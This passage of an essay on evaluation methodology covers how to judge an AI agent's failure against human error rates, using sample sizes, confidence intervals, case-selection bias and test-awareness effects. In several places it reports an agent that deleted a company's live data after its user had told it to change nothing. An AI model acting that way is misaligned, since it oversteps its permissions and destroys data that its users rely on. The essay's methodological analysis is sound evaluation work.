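The participants should be people who haven't heard about the failure, because people are bad at ignoring what they know, even when told to. If the case is famous, the evaluator will have to change the names and some details. The report should give the whole spread of results, for example that 11 engineers made a backup first, six asked for confirmation before deleting anything, and three removed the live data, though one of them noticed in time to recover it. That is much more useful to someone redesigning the system than "engineers would have avoided this".

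### What 20 engineers can show

If 3 of 20 engineers repeat the agent's error, the best estimate of the error rate is 15%. The 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 3% to 38%. So it is false that no competent engineer would have made the error, and probably true that most would have avoided it. But the evaluator still can't tell whether one engineer in 30 would make it or one in three.

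If none of the 20 engineers repeats the error, the evaluator still can't conclude that engineers don't make it, because true rates up to about 14% remain plausible (a one-sided 95% bound). At a rate of 14%, a group of 20 would make no errors about one time in 20, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 engineers with no errors, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

The agent should also repeat the task, because one failure doesn't show how often it fails. If it deletes the data in only 4 of 200 new runs, or 2%, the engineers are probably worse than the agent at the task it failed. If it does so in 60 of 200, or 30%, its observed failure rate is twice the engineers', but with only 20 engineers the difference could easily be due to chance. Running the agent another 1,000 times would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty is about the engineers' rate. With 15 errors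 among 100 engineers, the interval for their failure rate would narrow to about 9% to 24%, and the difference would be clear.

The choice of case can also bias the comparison. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* tested ten physicians on scans that included nine cancers missed in an emergency department. Each physician identified between two and four of the nine. This makes the original misses look understandable, but the result is weak evidence of how often physicians find cancer in general, because the nine were chosen from cancers already missed. Similarly, a test built from an agent's worst failures will tend to favour people. An evaluator who wants to know which is better overall should add tasks on which people failed, or draw tasks at random.

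### Would people behave normally in the test?

A re-run with twenty engineers at, say, $400 each for half a day would cost $8,000. That is too much for a minor bug but very little compared with what is at stake in a lawsuit or the release of a model that millions of people will use. Asking people what they would do is much cheaper, but their answers can be badly wrong, as in the experiments on harassment and phone searches. If the claim is that nobody competent would have made the error, the evaluator can save money by stopping the re-run as soon as one qualified participant makes it.

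A more serious objection is that people behave differently in a test. An engineer who knows that the database is a copy may be careless or unusually careful, so no standard correction will work. The evaluator could include a task that gives participants the chance to make a routine mistake whose frequency at work the company has recorded. If participants make that mistake half as often as employees do at work, the test probably underestimates the rate of the main error too.

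Participants may also expect a test to contain more problem cases than their normal work. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read 200 mammograms at their own workplaces, to keep conditions close to normal. They didn't know how many of the images showed cancer, but they knew it was more than usual, which would make most people look harder.

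An engineer who gets a single task from a safety researcher will be at least as suspicious. It would be better to hide the task among several ordinary paid jobs, ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, and report the results with and without those who guessed. Suspicion probably makes people more careful, so a low error rate among suspicious engineers is weak evidence about how often ordinary engineers make the same mistake. If suspicious engineers still delete the data, that is stronger evidence that ordinary engineers would too.

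### Harms that no error rate excuses

Sometimes the human error rate shouldn't determine the response to a mistake. Suppose a hospital finds that 15% of its nurses would give a tenfold overdose when using a confusing new pump. It would be unfair to single out the nurse who did, but the overdose would still be unacceptable, and the hospital should get rid of the pump. If an agent can destroy a company's only copy of its data with one command, the company should remove that power, whether engineers would misuse it one time in five or one time in 5,000.

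An agent may also do far more work than any person. If engineers make an error once in 10,000 tasks and an agent makes it once in 20,000, the agent is twice as reliable. But if the agent does a hundred times as many tasks, it will make 50 times as many errors. Comparing error rates isn't enough to decide whether that is tolerable, because it also depends on how much harm each error does.

Absolute standards also have drawbacks. Changing Lanes warns that if every crash in a busy street counts as the software's fault, companies may run robotaxis only on wide, empty roads after midnight. It seems sensible to keep such standards for severe harms that a design change can prevent, and to accept some comparison with people for the rest, since a city can't redesign its streets so that no child ever runs into the road.

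### What to write when nobody can measure it

Many failures can't be re-run because the logs are gone, the situation is too dangerous to recreate, or everyone qualified already knows how it ended. An evaluator can still say useful things about these failures without comparing them to an imagined human.

A statement about what the system *should* have done needs a rule but no human comparator. A report on a case like Lemkin's could say: "The agent deleted live data after its user had told it to change nothing. It should not have been able to do this. We do not know how many engineers would have made the same error." Physical limits alone may be enough to support a statement about what a human *could* have done.

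If someone needs a number to make a decision, the evaluator can give a rough range and say where it came from. For example, the evaluator could write, "We guess that between 1 and 10 engineers in 100 would have deleted the data. This is based on the opinions of three database administrators, and nobody has tested it." The evaluator should then check whether the decision would be the same at both ends of the range. If the company would take away the agent's permission to delete data in either case, it doesn't need a better estimate.
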